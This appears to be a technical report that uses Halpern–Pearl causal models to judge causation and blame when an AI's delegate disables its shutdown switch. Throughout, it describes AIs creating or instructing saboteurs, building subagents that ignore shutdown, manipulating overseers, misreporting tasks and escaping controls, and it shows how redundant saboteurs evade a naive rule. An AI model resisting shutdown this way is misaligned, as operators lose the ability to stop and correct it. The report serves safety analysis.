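# Causation, responsibility and blame when an AI's delegate disables its shutdown: worked causal models

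## The shutdown scenario and how a causal model describes it

In AI safety, the shutdown problem is how to build a capable AI system that stops when its operators tell it to. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) splits this into three demands. The system must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Simple programs don't pose this problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no means of stopping anyone from switching it off.

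The problem arises when a system can act on the wider world and chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. A system that has stopped running achieves little, so for a great many goals, actions that keep it running score better than actions that let it stop. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand in this literature, and Thornley notes that readers who object to them can substitute "acts like it wants".

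An AI could disable its own shutdown button, instruct another agent to do so, or create an agent that does it unasked. An agent that the AI creates, instructs or oversees is its delegate. If a delegate disables the button, the operators can press it and the system will keep running, even though the AI itself never touched the button. Whether the AI caused the failed shutdown, and how much responsibility and blame it bears, depends on what "cause" means, and the leading definitions disagree.

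### Why an AI might build agents that ignore the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) identified delegates as a weak point early, in *Corrigibility*. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off, and they list five requirements for such a system's objective. The fourth is that the objective should favour building subagents and successors only in so far as those agents also obey shutdown commands. They then show that a well-known remedy for the rest of the problem does not meet this requirement.

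The remedy is utility indifference, an idea of the researcher Stuart Armstrong. In the simplest version the AI acts once, the operators press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. Two scores are in play: N, for doing the ordinary task well, and S, for shutting down properly. If nobody presses, the AI receives N. If somebody presses, it receives S plus a correction, which depends on what the AI did at the start:

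correction = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

Adding S to this correction cancels the expected S, so on average the AI receives the N it could expect without a press, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore gains nothing by guarding the button or by provoking someone to press it.

The cancellation also removes any reason for the AI to care whether its delegates obey. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software which halts the machines on a press gives an expected N of 99 and an expected S of 0. Software that ignores the button takes slightly less effort to write, so N is 100, but S is −1,000 because the machines would carry on after the order to stop. For the halting software, the correction is 99 and the total after a press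 is 0 + 99 = 99. For the software that ignores the button, the correction is 1,100 and the total after a press is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The AI therefore writes the software that ignores the button to gain one point, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving on the ordinary task and however large the damage to shutdown. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but leaves an AI that acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles as a result.

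The AI in the example will not give up anything to keep its shutdown button working on the agents it builds, though nothing in the example makes it oppose the button.

Causal indifference, a later proposal that Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse in *Human Control*, does better here. It scores each plan in two situations that the designer imposes by hand, one with a request to stop and one without, and adds the two scores. With the same invented numbers, the halting software scores 99 + 0 = 99 and the other scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the AI builds machines that halt. However, such an AI need not keep its overseer properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, it manipulates the overseer, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown that he or she would have preferred, and the expected benefit to the human is −1/4.

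More recently, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the demand on delegates "corrigible progeny" and argues that earlier methods meet the five demands only in part. His design keeps five objectives separate and ranks them, with deference to the human first and the ordinary task last. He claims a limit on the probability of any safety violation by agents built to his specification, including agents that spawn further agents. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules. A delegate could therefore still disable an off switch, and we would then need to work out who caused what.

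### Delegation in practice

By 2026, AI agents commonly delegate work to other agents. A coding agent repairing a large program will often start further agents to search files or run tests, then combine their results. Other agents run around the clock with their own e-mail accounts and scheduled tasks, and exchange messages with agents that belong to someone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents of this second type for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and several agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. One agent disabled its own e-mail client in a dispute over a confidential message. The team's summary of failures does not include a delegate disabling another system's off switch.

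An incident in July 2026 was far larger. During internal security tests at OpenAI, agents got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The commentary doesn't describe an operator ordering the agents to stop, or a delegate defeating such an order. Its proposed remedy, a "stand-down drill", nonetheless addresses something close to the shutdown scenario. In the drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have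 lost their access and ceased to act. The commentary recommends running it on agents working as a team.

The following cases are hypothetical. They combine elements of these episodes in situations involving an off switch, to test what one would say about them.

### A rule that needs a definition

Designers could require that shutdown always work, and Carey and Everitt's notion of obedience comes close to this. In their model the shutdown event covers the AI "and any subagents", and a policy is obedient if all of them stop, with probability 1, whenever a request to stop is imposed. The model also separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an AI that tries to obey but cannot, because it earlier created agents that will not stop.

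This standard is sensible for a whole installation but too coarse for judging the AI's conduct, because the system fails the test whether an outsider cuts the wire to the off switch or the AI builds the saboteur itself. An AI ordered to preserve shutdown above all else would cause a different problem. Soares and colleagues expect that it would use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down.

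A narrower rule would forbid the AI only from causing the shutdown to fail, so the AI would not have to answer for outsiders. But the rule leaves "cause" undefined, and what it forbids depends on that word's meaning. If causing the failure means touching the switch, the AI may delegate the sabotage. If it means doing something without which the shutdown would have worked, an AI that sends a saboteur does not break the rule when a second saboteur stood ready, since the shutdown would have failed anyway. If it means contributing in any way, the engineers who first turned the AI on broke the rule, and the AI can hardly act without breaking it. A developer testing an AI against the rule would get a pass or a fail depending on which meaning the test used.

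### Variables, equations, context and intervention

Causal models date back to the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Philosophers have since used them to analyse causation in particular cases, as this report does. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the computer scientist Halpern (2015) distinguishes general causal statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from statements about actual causes, such as the claim that one man's smoking gave him cancer last year. "Careless delegation makes shutdown less reliable" is a general statement, while "this AI's creation of this delegate caused this shutdown to fail" is a claim about an actual cause.

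A causal model consists of variables and of equations that fix how each variable's value depends on the others. The simplest version of the shutdown scenario is the creation case. An AI creates a delegate, the delegate's design disposes it to sabotage, and the delegate disables the AI's off switch. Four variables describe it, each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- C: the AI creates the delegate.
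- U: the delegate's design is such that, if the delegate exists, it will disable the switch.
- D: the delegate disables the switch.
- F: the shutdown fails, meaning that the operators press the button and the system keeps running.

Two equations connect them:

D = C AND U

F = D

"C AND U" is 1 only when both C and U are 1. Later cases also use OR, which is 1 when at least one of its parts is 1, and NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. U describes a design, not an event, so it has a value even if the AI never creates the delegate, much as a blueprint can contain a fault before anyone builds the house.

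Halpern distinguishes variables whose values the model explains from background variables, whose values come from outside it. The full model of the creation case therefore has two more equations, C = c and U = u, where the background variable c stands for whatever led the AI to create a delegate and u for whatever gave the design its fault. A choice of values for the background variables is a context. In the creation case the context is c = 1 and u = 1, shortened here to "C = U = 1". In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Judea Pearl take the context and the equations as given when they ask what caused what. Uncertainty about either is considered only when judging blame.

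Solving the model means working through the equations in order. The context gives C = 1 and U = 1, so D = 1 AND 1 = 1, and F = 1. The delegate therefore disables the switch and the shutdown fails. Halpern restricts his definitions to models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through other variables. Such models always have exactly one solution, which this procedure finds.

An intervention shows what would have happened otherwise by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting C to 0 replaces C = c with C = 0. The background has not changed, so U is still 1. The faulty design still exists, but nobody has made anything from it. Then D = (0 AND 1) = 0 and F = 0, so without the delegate the operators' order takes effect. Halpern writes this result as [C ← 0](F = 0), which means "if C were set to 0, F would be 0". Only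 variables with their own equations can be intervened on, which is why the model needs the equations C = c and U = u.

| | C | U | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention: C ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention: U ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention: D ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row someone blocks the delegate at the last moment. F becomes 0, but C and U keep the value 1, because stopping the delegate does not undo its creation. A causal equation such as D = C AND U determines the left side from the right, never the reverse. Setting D to 0 therefore does not imply that C or U is 0, even though D = 0 would imply this in ordinary algebra. Halpern makes the same point with X = U + Y, which does not by itself let one find Y's value by subtraction.

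The model has no variable for pressing the button, because the operators press it in every case considered here. If we added one, P, the last equation would become F = P AND D, and setting P to 0 would give F = 0, since a shutdown that nobody orders cannot fail. By the simplest test for a cause, the operators would then have caused the failed shutdown by pressing the button, which few people would accept. Leaving P out treats the pressing as part of the background. Under Halpern's definitions, an event is a cause only relative to a model and a context, so someone who disputes a verdict may be disputing the model.

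F is also crude, because it records only whether the system keeps running, not how it shuts down. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI that is partway through putting up a building should drop control of its machines at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has started. Carey and Everitt would like the AI to stop influencing the world and hand back control responsibly.

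### Five verdicts to test the definitions against

Halpern says that he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of cause is "right", and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. For the shutdown scenario, one useful check is whether a definition gives the answers that people ordinarily would. The five verdicts below are assumptions about those answers. Evidence presented later, on how people judge those who act through others, could count against some of them.

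The verdicts cover causation, responsibility and blame. Causation is a yes-or-no question about one outcome. Responsibility is a degree from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the failure traces back to the AI's act. Blame also depends on what the AI could have known before it acted. None of this requires an AI to be a moral agent. Shapira and colleagues keep the word "responsibility" for people and institutions, but here it refers only to this measure, which doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

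1. An AI that creates or instructs a saboteur is fully responsible for the failed shutdown, as much as if it had disabled the switch itself. The delegate may be fully responsible too. Two parties can each bear full responsibility for one outcome.
2. A waiting backup does not lessen the AI's responsibility. Suppose that a second agent, which has nothing to do with the AI, would have disabled the switch if the delegate had not. The delegate still did it, and the AI still sent the delegate.
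3. An AI whose delegate declined did not cause the failure, though it was at fault. Suppose that the AI hands its delegate a key to the off switch, the delegate leaves the key unused, and somebody else disables the switch by another route. Handing over the key was wrong, and it played no part in what happened.
4. Not restraining one's own delegate counts as a cause, and a bystander's inaction does not. An AI that oversees a delegate and lets it go ahead has a hand in the result. An unrelated agent that could also have stepped in has none.
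5. Sabotage that nobody could foresee carries little blame. An AI may check a design with care, find nothing wrong with it, and create a delegate that turns out to be a saboteur. Its act caused the failure, and most people would hold little against it.

The fourth verdict, on bystanders, is the easiest to doubt. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to repair a broken shutdown mechanism, or at least to tell the programmers that it is broken. If an AI with that duty watches another system's delegate cut the wire and reports nothing, it looks more like a negligent guard than an innocent bystander. The bystander in this verdict must therefore be an agent without that duty.

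## But-for causation when the AI creates or instructs the delegate

The simplest definition of "cause" is what lawyers call the but-for test: an act caused an injury if, but for the act, the injury would not have occurred. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) traces the idea back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that without the cause the effect "never had existed". In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 ruling on employment discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court described the method as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

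Halpern gives the test an exact form. In a given model and context, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if two conditions hold:

- X = x and Y = y both actually happened.
- X has some other value, x′, such that if X were set to x′, Y would not be y.

An act is a but-for cause of an outcome if at least one alternative to the act would have prevented that outcome. The everyday wording of the test leaves open which alternative to consider. Suppose the AI could have built no delegate, this delegate, or another with the same fault. Building this one is still a but-for cause of the failed shutdown, because the shutdown would have worked if the AI had built none.

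In the creation case, the AI created the delegate and the shutdown failed, so the first condition holds. Setting C to 0 gave F = 0, so the second condition holds too. The AI's creation of the delegate is therefore a but-for cause of the failure.

This result holds under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions of causation (2001, 2005 and 2015), because Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under each of them. The definitions test whether the effect depends on the cause while holding some other variables at chosen values. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes a but-for cause as the special case in which no other variables need to be held.

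### Instructing instead of creating

Now suppose that the delegate already exists and the AI orders it to disable the switch. Let I = 1 mean that the AI gives the order. The delegate obeys, and without the order it would have left the switch alone:

D = I

F = D

Setting I to 0 gives D = 0 and F = 0, so the instruction is a but-for cause, just as the creation was. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the delegate would have done nothing without the instruction. If the delegate had already decided on the sabotage, withholding the instruction would change nothing, so the instruction would not be a but-for cause.

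Most people would distinguish the two cases because an AI that gives the order knows what it is asking for, while an AI that creates a delegate may not know that the delegate's design is flawed. The equations have no variable for what the AI knew, so this difference affects blame but not causation.

The AI is not the only cause in either case. In the creation case, the faulty design (U = 1) and the delegate's own act (D = 1) also pass the but-for test, since setting either to 0 gives F = 0. Lawyers accept that an event can have more than one but-for cause. The Supreme Court's example in *Bostock* is a car accident that happens both because the defendant ran a red light and because of something the plaintiff did. According to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020), some courts had misread the test as requiring a sole cause. Under the correct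 reading, the AI and its delegate can both be causes, and neither can deny being a cause by blaming the other.

### The people who switched the AI on

The trouble is that the test is just as generous further upstream. Let H = 1 mean that the human operators launch the AI, and suppose that the AI, once running, creates the delegate:

C = H

D = C AND U

F = D

Setting H to 0 gives C = 0, then D = 0, then F = 0, so the launch is a but-for cause of the failed shutdown. This result doesn't depend on there being no AI to shut down when H = 0. If H = 0 instead means that the operators launch a different AI, one that builds no delegates, that AI stops when they press the button, so the launch of the first AI is still a but-for cause.

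The test therefore does not distinguish the AI that built the saboteur from the people who switched that AI on. The company that financed the AI and the engineers who designed its chips would also pass the test if the model had variables for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* makes the same objection, using the defeat of the Spanish Armada as an example. The defeat probably depended on timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity, and it also depended on Martian spaceships not coming to Spain's aid.

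But-for dependence does not always carry through a chain. Halpern discusses a patient, Billy, whose Monday doctor gives him a dose of medicine. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had not, and two doses would kill him. Monday's dose is a but-for cause of Tuesday's doctor giving none, and the lack of a second dose is a but-for cause of Billy being alive. But Monday's dose is not a but-for cause of his being alive, because without it he would have had his single dose on Tuesday. Dependence does carry through the shutdown chain, because with U = 1 the equations reduce to F = H.

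A modeller can still exclude the operators as causes by moving the launch into the background, because only variables with their own equations can be causes. Halpern points out that lawyers separate causes from mere conditions, such as the oxygen that a forest fire needs, and he suggests that a model puts conditions in the background. Putting C there would exclude the AI in the same way. Halpern thinks it is a merit that people then argue about the model. That is reasonable in a court, where two sides can contest the model, but less so when a developer writes the model and its own conduct is one of the candidate causes.

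Courts sometimes also narrow the question by testing only the aspect of the act that made it wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a speeding train arrives at a spot just as a tree is falling there. The tree would have missed the train at a lawful speed, but also at most other speeds above the limit, so the speeding as such was not necessary for the accident. Similarly, if operators launch the AI without an audit that would have missed the fault anyway, the launch is a but-for cause of the failed shutdown, but skipping the audit is not.

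### A script or a deliberating agent

The operators' more natural defence is that the AI made its own decision to build the delegate. The AI might have a similar defence, that the delegate made its own decision to disable the shutdown. Whether either defence works depends on whether an intervening decision breaks the causal chain.

The equation for D is the same whether the delegate is a script or an agent that weighs its options. If it is a script, a fixed list of commands, U = 1 means that one of the commands overwrites the shutdown program, and D = C AND U. If it is an agent, U = 1 means that its goals and reasoning lead it to disable the switch, and again D = C AND U. Adding a variable J for the agent's conclusion that sabotage is worthwhile gives J = C AND U and D = J, and setting C to 0 still leads to F = 0. Halpern treats human choices the same way. In his forest-fire example, a background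 variable covers the psychological conditions that make an arsonist drop the match.

Scripts and agents differ in whether they adapt to the effects of their actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. To represent this, let V = 1 mean that disabling the switch keeps the system running, and let V = 0 mean that the operators have a hidden second switch, which the delegate knows about. The outcome becomes F = D AND V. The script's behaviour doesn't depend on V, so its equation is still D = C AND U. The agent has no reason to disable the switch when V = 0, so its equation is D = C AND U AND V.

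| | Script: D | Script: F | Agent: D | Agent: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens (V = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention: C ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention: V ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two delegates behave differently only in the bottom row, where the script sabotages a useless switch and the agent does not. Whether the AI's act was a but-for cause depends only on the rows above it, which are the same for both delegates.

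Courts do consider decisions, but only after they have established but-for causation, or "cause in fact". They then turn to "proximate cause", which excludes causes that are too remote or indirect. In an example that Halpern takes from the legal theorists Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne is legally a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he acted out of malice, although the fire depended on her spill in both cases.

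According to the encyclopedia, a later actor relieves an earlier one in this way only if the later actor is a responsible agent, acts voluntarily and usually with intent, and acts independently of any motive that the earlier person supplied. The last requirement defeats the AI's defence if the AI instructed the delegate, and probably also if it deliberately built the delegate to sabotage. It is less clear what follows if the AI copied a design without noticing the fault. The operators' position depends on whether an AI can be a responsible agent at all, since the doctrine concerns human actors. If it cannot, its decision does not shield them.

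California has settled part of this by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence when it analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Air Canada had earlier tried a similar defence after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the claim and made the airline pay.

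Under the statute, claimants must still prove causation, and defendants may offer evidence against it. Operators in California could not argue in their defense that the delegate decided for itself, but they could argue that the shutdown would have failed anyway.

### Which failure needs a cause

That argument depends on how we describe the failure. Suppose a manager scheduled a shutdown drill for noon but could just as well have chosen three o'clock. The sabotage would have defeated the drill at either hour, so the scheduling is a but-for cause of "the shutdown fails at noon" but not of "the shutdown fails".

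Describing the outcome in more detail can add but-for causes but never remove them. If removing an act would have made the shutdown work, removing it would also have prevented the shutdown from failing at noon by a particular route. But an act can be a but-for cause of the detailed outcome without being a but-for cause of the broader one. Monday's dose, for example, is a but-for cause of Billy being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday, but not of his being alive.

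This makes a detailed description of the outcome tempting when the plain one gives the wrong answer. Suppose the delegate deletes the shutdown program at 11:50, a corroded wire in the switch snaps at 11:55, and the operators press the button at noon. With W = 1 for the snapped wire, F = D OR W. Setting C to 0 gives D = 0 but leaves F = 1, so the AI is not a but-for cause of the failure. Now replace F with a variable Q, which is 0 if the shutdown works, 1 if it fails through the deleted program, and 2 if it fails through the wire alone. Without the delegate, Q would have been 2 instead of 1. The AI therefore caused the shutdown to fail *through the deleted program*, and the wire did not, since mending it would have left Q at 1.

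Most people would agree with both answers, but the method is suspect. Halpern considers a similar variable for a bottle that either of two children might have broken, and says that using it "borders on cheating", because whoever defines the variable must already know which child did it. The method has another problem. Under the official commentary on the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the test is whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did without the defendant's act. The encyclopedia's objection is that enough detail of this kind seems to make everything a cause of everything else. The manager who chose noon would then be a cause of the failed shutdown.

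Courts have also tried a more modest repair, which counts an act as a cause if it brought the harm forward. This works for a house that one fire burns down just before another arrives, and for the switch, which stopped working at 11:50 instead of 11:55. It does not work for the shutdown, which would have failed at noon in either case. Under this test, the same AI would violate a rule against causing the switch to break but not a rule against causing the shutdown to fail. We therefore always judge the plain outcome, F = 1, and rely on the definition of cause to handle such cases.

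### When somebody else would have done it

The but-for test's worst defect is that it can imply nobody's act caused a shutdown failure, even when delegates disabled the switch. Suppose two unconnected AIs each create a delegate, and both delegates disable the switch at the same moment, either act being enough. Let D1 and D2 equal 1 if the first and second delegates act, and let F equal 1 if shutdown fails in any way. Then F = D1 OR D2, with D1 = D2 = 1. Setting D1 to 0 leaves F = (0 OR 1) = 1, and setting D2 to 0 leaves F = (1 OR 0) = 1. So neither delegate's act nor either AI's decision to create its delegate is a but-for cause. Shutdown works only if we remove both acts.

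A second saboteur that merely stands ready has the same effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) identifies these two patterns, overdetermination and pre-emption, as the ones that make a but-for test fail when it is applied to one candidate cause at a time.

An AI could even create both saboteurs itself, in separate acts, with each saboteur able to make the shutdown fail alone. Neither act would be a but-for cause, because the shutdown would have failed without it. An inspector who checked the acts one by one would therefore find no breach of a rule against causing a failed shutdown, but would have found one if the AI had created only one saboteur.

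Judges have long faced this problem, usually in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house. Neither fire is a cause under the but-for test, and according to the encyclopedia, legal decision-makers have found this conclusion absurd. Courts hold both fire-starters liable if both are culpable, and they almost always hold a culpable fire-starter liable even if the other fire was natural. This was less settled in the 1920s, when the American legal scholar Henry Edgerton observed that a culpable defendant escaped liability if the other fire had an innocent origin, and concluded that causation in law was a matter of policy. If one fire arrives first and destroys the house, courts hold only the person who started that fire liable.

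To reach these results, the American Law Institute told courts to ask whether the act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A but-for cause always qualified, and other acts could too. The test handles merging fires largely because it is vague enough to let judges follow their intuitions where the but-for test fails. That may be adequate for a jury, but a set of equations can't be used to compute whether a factor is "substantial".

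The alternative is to still look for dependence, but in altered circumstances. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) summarizes this approach as counting an event as a cause if it would pass the but-for test with certain other variables held fixed, possibly at values they did not actually have. In the case of the two delegates, if we hold D2 at 0, the equation becomes F = D1, so the outcome depends on the first delegate's act. By the same reasoning, holding D1 at 0 makes it depend on the second's. The difficulty is to say which variables we may hold fixed, and at what values, without also counting harmless bystanders as causes.

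## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions, tested on three delegates

Halpern and Pearl answered this question in 2001 and revised their answer in 2005, and Halpern gave a third answer alone in 2015. The three answers differ on which variables we may set and to what values. As a result, they also differ on whether an AI caused the shutdown to fail when it gave a redundant order or handed over a key that nobody used.

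### Three versions of one condition

In every version a candidate cause is an event X = x, where X is one variable or several taken together. It must meet three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1, AC2 and AC3. With F = 1 as the outcome, they are:

- AC1: X = x and F = 1 both actually happened.
- AC2: F depends on X in suitably altered circumstances.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2 by itself.

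AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. If an AI's order to a saboteur is a cause, "the AI gave the order and rotated its log files" is not a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2, which has to handle cases like this one from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet intuitively it is the cause. If we imagine that Billy doesn't throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, as it should, but the same method would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause if we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. AC2 therefore needs one clause that permits such alterations and another that limits them.

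The original version sorts the variables into two groups. W contains the variables that we may alter. Z contains X and everything else, in particular whatever lies on the route from X to the outcome. X = x passes if we can find a grouping, a setting w for the variables in W, and another value x′ for X, such that both of these hold:

(a) [X ← x′, W ← w](F = 0)

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*](F = 1), for every subset Z′ of Z

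z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z. Clause (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances. Clause (b) returns X to its actual value, keeps the alterations, and requires the outcome to occur no matter which variables in Z, if any, we also return to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern explain in *Responsibility and Blame* that this clause ensures that X alone is enough to bring about the outcome. The alterations may only remove side effects that were hiding X's influence.

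Clause (b) excludes Billy as a cause, provided that the model has a variable for whether his rock hits the intact bottle. If we cancel Suzy's throw, keep Billy's, and set that variable to its actual value of 0 (no hit), the bottle survives and the clause fails.

Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 update with a story about a prisoner. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the original version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death. The updated version keeps clause (a) and strengthens clause (b):

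(b, updated) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*](F = 1), for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now occur even if we make only some of the alterations and leave the others undone.

The 2015 version responds to a series of cases that critics found the updated version gets wrong. One from Livengood shows how far-fetched the updated version's alterations can be. Seventeen people vote for one candidate, two vote for another, and nobody votes for a third. Under the updated version, each of the two losing voters is a cause of the winner's victory. This is because the definition lets us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had chosen the third candidate, making the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the losing voters then switches to the third candidate, the result is a tie. Without the third candidate on the ballot, the losing voters are not causes.

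Halpern had dealt with such cases by adding variables to the model or by ranking worlds according to how normal they are, and he did not find these repairs fully satisfactory. His modified version instead forbids altered values altogether. We may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had, written w*:

(a, modified) [X ← x′, W ← w*](F = 0)

His reason is that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to the facts that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. So we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, 0, and if we then cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. The modified version needs no clause (b), since restoring X to its actual value while the variables in W keep theirs reproduces what happened.

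In all three versions, the witness is the combination of W, its values, and x′ that reveals the dependence. Checking a proposed witness under the modified version means solving the equations once. Under the updated version, we must also check every combination of W′ and Z′, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable.

### The delegate that had already decided

In the willing-delegate case, the AI instructs a delegate to disable the off switch (I = 1), but the delegate had already decided to do it (O = 1). Either would have been enough:

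D = I OR O

F = D

The instruction therefore fails the but-for test.

For the original definition, we put O in W and set it to 0. If I = 0, then D = 0 and F = 0, so clause (a) holds. If I = 1, then D = 1 and F = 1, and returning D to its actual value of 1 changes nothing, so clause (b) holds too. The updated definition adds a check in which we do not set O, and F is also 1 there. The instruction is a cause under both definitions.

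The modified version lets us hold variables only at their actual values, so we may not hold O at 0 while testing I alone. Changing I leaves F at 1 whichever of O, D and F we hold at 1, if any, so the instruction alone is not a cause. Changing I and O together makes F 0. Neither change is enough without the other, so AC3 holds and the pair "I = 1 and O = 1" is a cause. Halpern calls each member of such a combination part of a cause, and he remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this version.

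He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both of the others. The willing-delegate case shows how the proof works. Changing I and O together makes F = 0. To show that I is a cause on its own under the original version, we move O into W and set it to 0. Clause (a) then holds, because changing I as well gives the same two changes. Clause (b) also holds. If it failed, F would be 0 with the instruction in place and O at 0, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. Changing O alone would then have been enough, and AC3 would have ruled out the pair. The argument for the updated version is similar.

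The converse is false. Livengood's losing voters are causes under the updated version but not even parts of causes under the modified one. The winner loses only if at least eight of the winner's voters switch, and those eight are enough if they all vote for the runner-up.

By verdict 1, an AI that orders sabotage is fully responsible for the result. The original and updated versions agree that its order is at least a cause. A developer who writes a rule against causing failed shutdowns, and defines "cause" by the modified version, has to add that being part of a cause also breaks the rule. Otherwise the AI could order sabotage from any delegate already inclined to commit it without breaking the rule. The delegate would break the rule even without this addition, because its act (D = 1) is a but-for cause.

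### The backup that never acts

In the backup case, the AI instructs delegate 1, which obeys. A second agent, which is not the AI's, acts only if delegate 1 does not:

D1 = I

D2 = NOT D1

F = D1 OR D2

| | I | D1 | D2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intervention: I ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions: I ← 0, D2 ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows that the but-for test fails because the backup steps in when the AI holds back. The bottom row is the witness. The second agent in fact did nothing, so even the modified version lets us hold D2 at its actual value of 0. The shutdown then depends on the AI's instruction. Because the witness uses only actual values, clause (b) holds automatically in the other two versions. The instruction is therefore a cause under all three, as verdict 2 requires.

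This result depends on D2 being in the model. If we had recorded only that a backup was ready (B = 1) and written F = I OR B, we would have the equations of the willing-delegate case. The instruction and the backup's readiness would then each be only part of a cause under the modified version. To separate the two agents, we must represent what the second one actually did, by writing D2 = B AND NOT D1. Readiness is then neither a cause nor part of one under any version. To test it under the original version, for example, we cancel the instruction and keep B = 1, but clause (b) lets us return D2 to 0, and then nobody disables the switch.

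In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl conclude from the rock-throwing story that, to argue that one candidate rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value would have been different if the other had been the cause. They compare this with evidence in court, such as the side of the body on which a bullet entered. Similar evidence for an off switch might be an access log that records whose credentials opened the control panel.

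The witness in the bottom row is still an odd world, because delegate 1 fails and the backup does nothing, even though the backup always acts when delegate 1 fails. Chockler and Halpern mention a 2001 refinement that would limit the contingencies to "allowable" settings, and they worry about the same kind of world in the rock-throwing case. If B is in the model, we can avoid this under the original and updated versions by setting B to 0, meaning no backup stood ready, but not under the modified version, because B was actually 1.

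### The key that nobody uses

In the unused-key case, the AI gives delegate 1 a key to the off switch (E = 1). Delegate 1 declines to use it (D1 = 0), and an unconnected agent disables the switch by another route (D2 = 1):

F = (E AND D1) OR D2

This case has the same form as the prisoner story, with the AI as the man who loads the gun. The other agent's act is a but-for cause of the failure, since setting D2 to 0 gives F = 0.

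Handing over the key can affect F only if delegate 1 uses it and the other agent does not act, so any witness for E must set D1 to 1 and D2 to 0. The original version permits these settings. Under them, F is 0 without the key and 1 with it, so both clauses hold and E = 1 is a cause.

The updated version also requires the shutdown to fail when we make only one of the two alterations. If we set D2 to 0 and leave D1 as it was, the AI has handed over the key, the delegate declines to use it, the other agent does nothing, and the shutdown works. Clause (b) therefore fails, and E is not a cause. The modified version allows neither alteration, because D1 was actually 0 and D2 was actually 1. E is not part of a cause under the modified version either, because by Halpern's theorem it would then be a cause under the updated version. Verdict 3 holds under the updated and modified versions and fails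 under the original.

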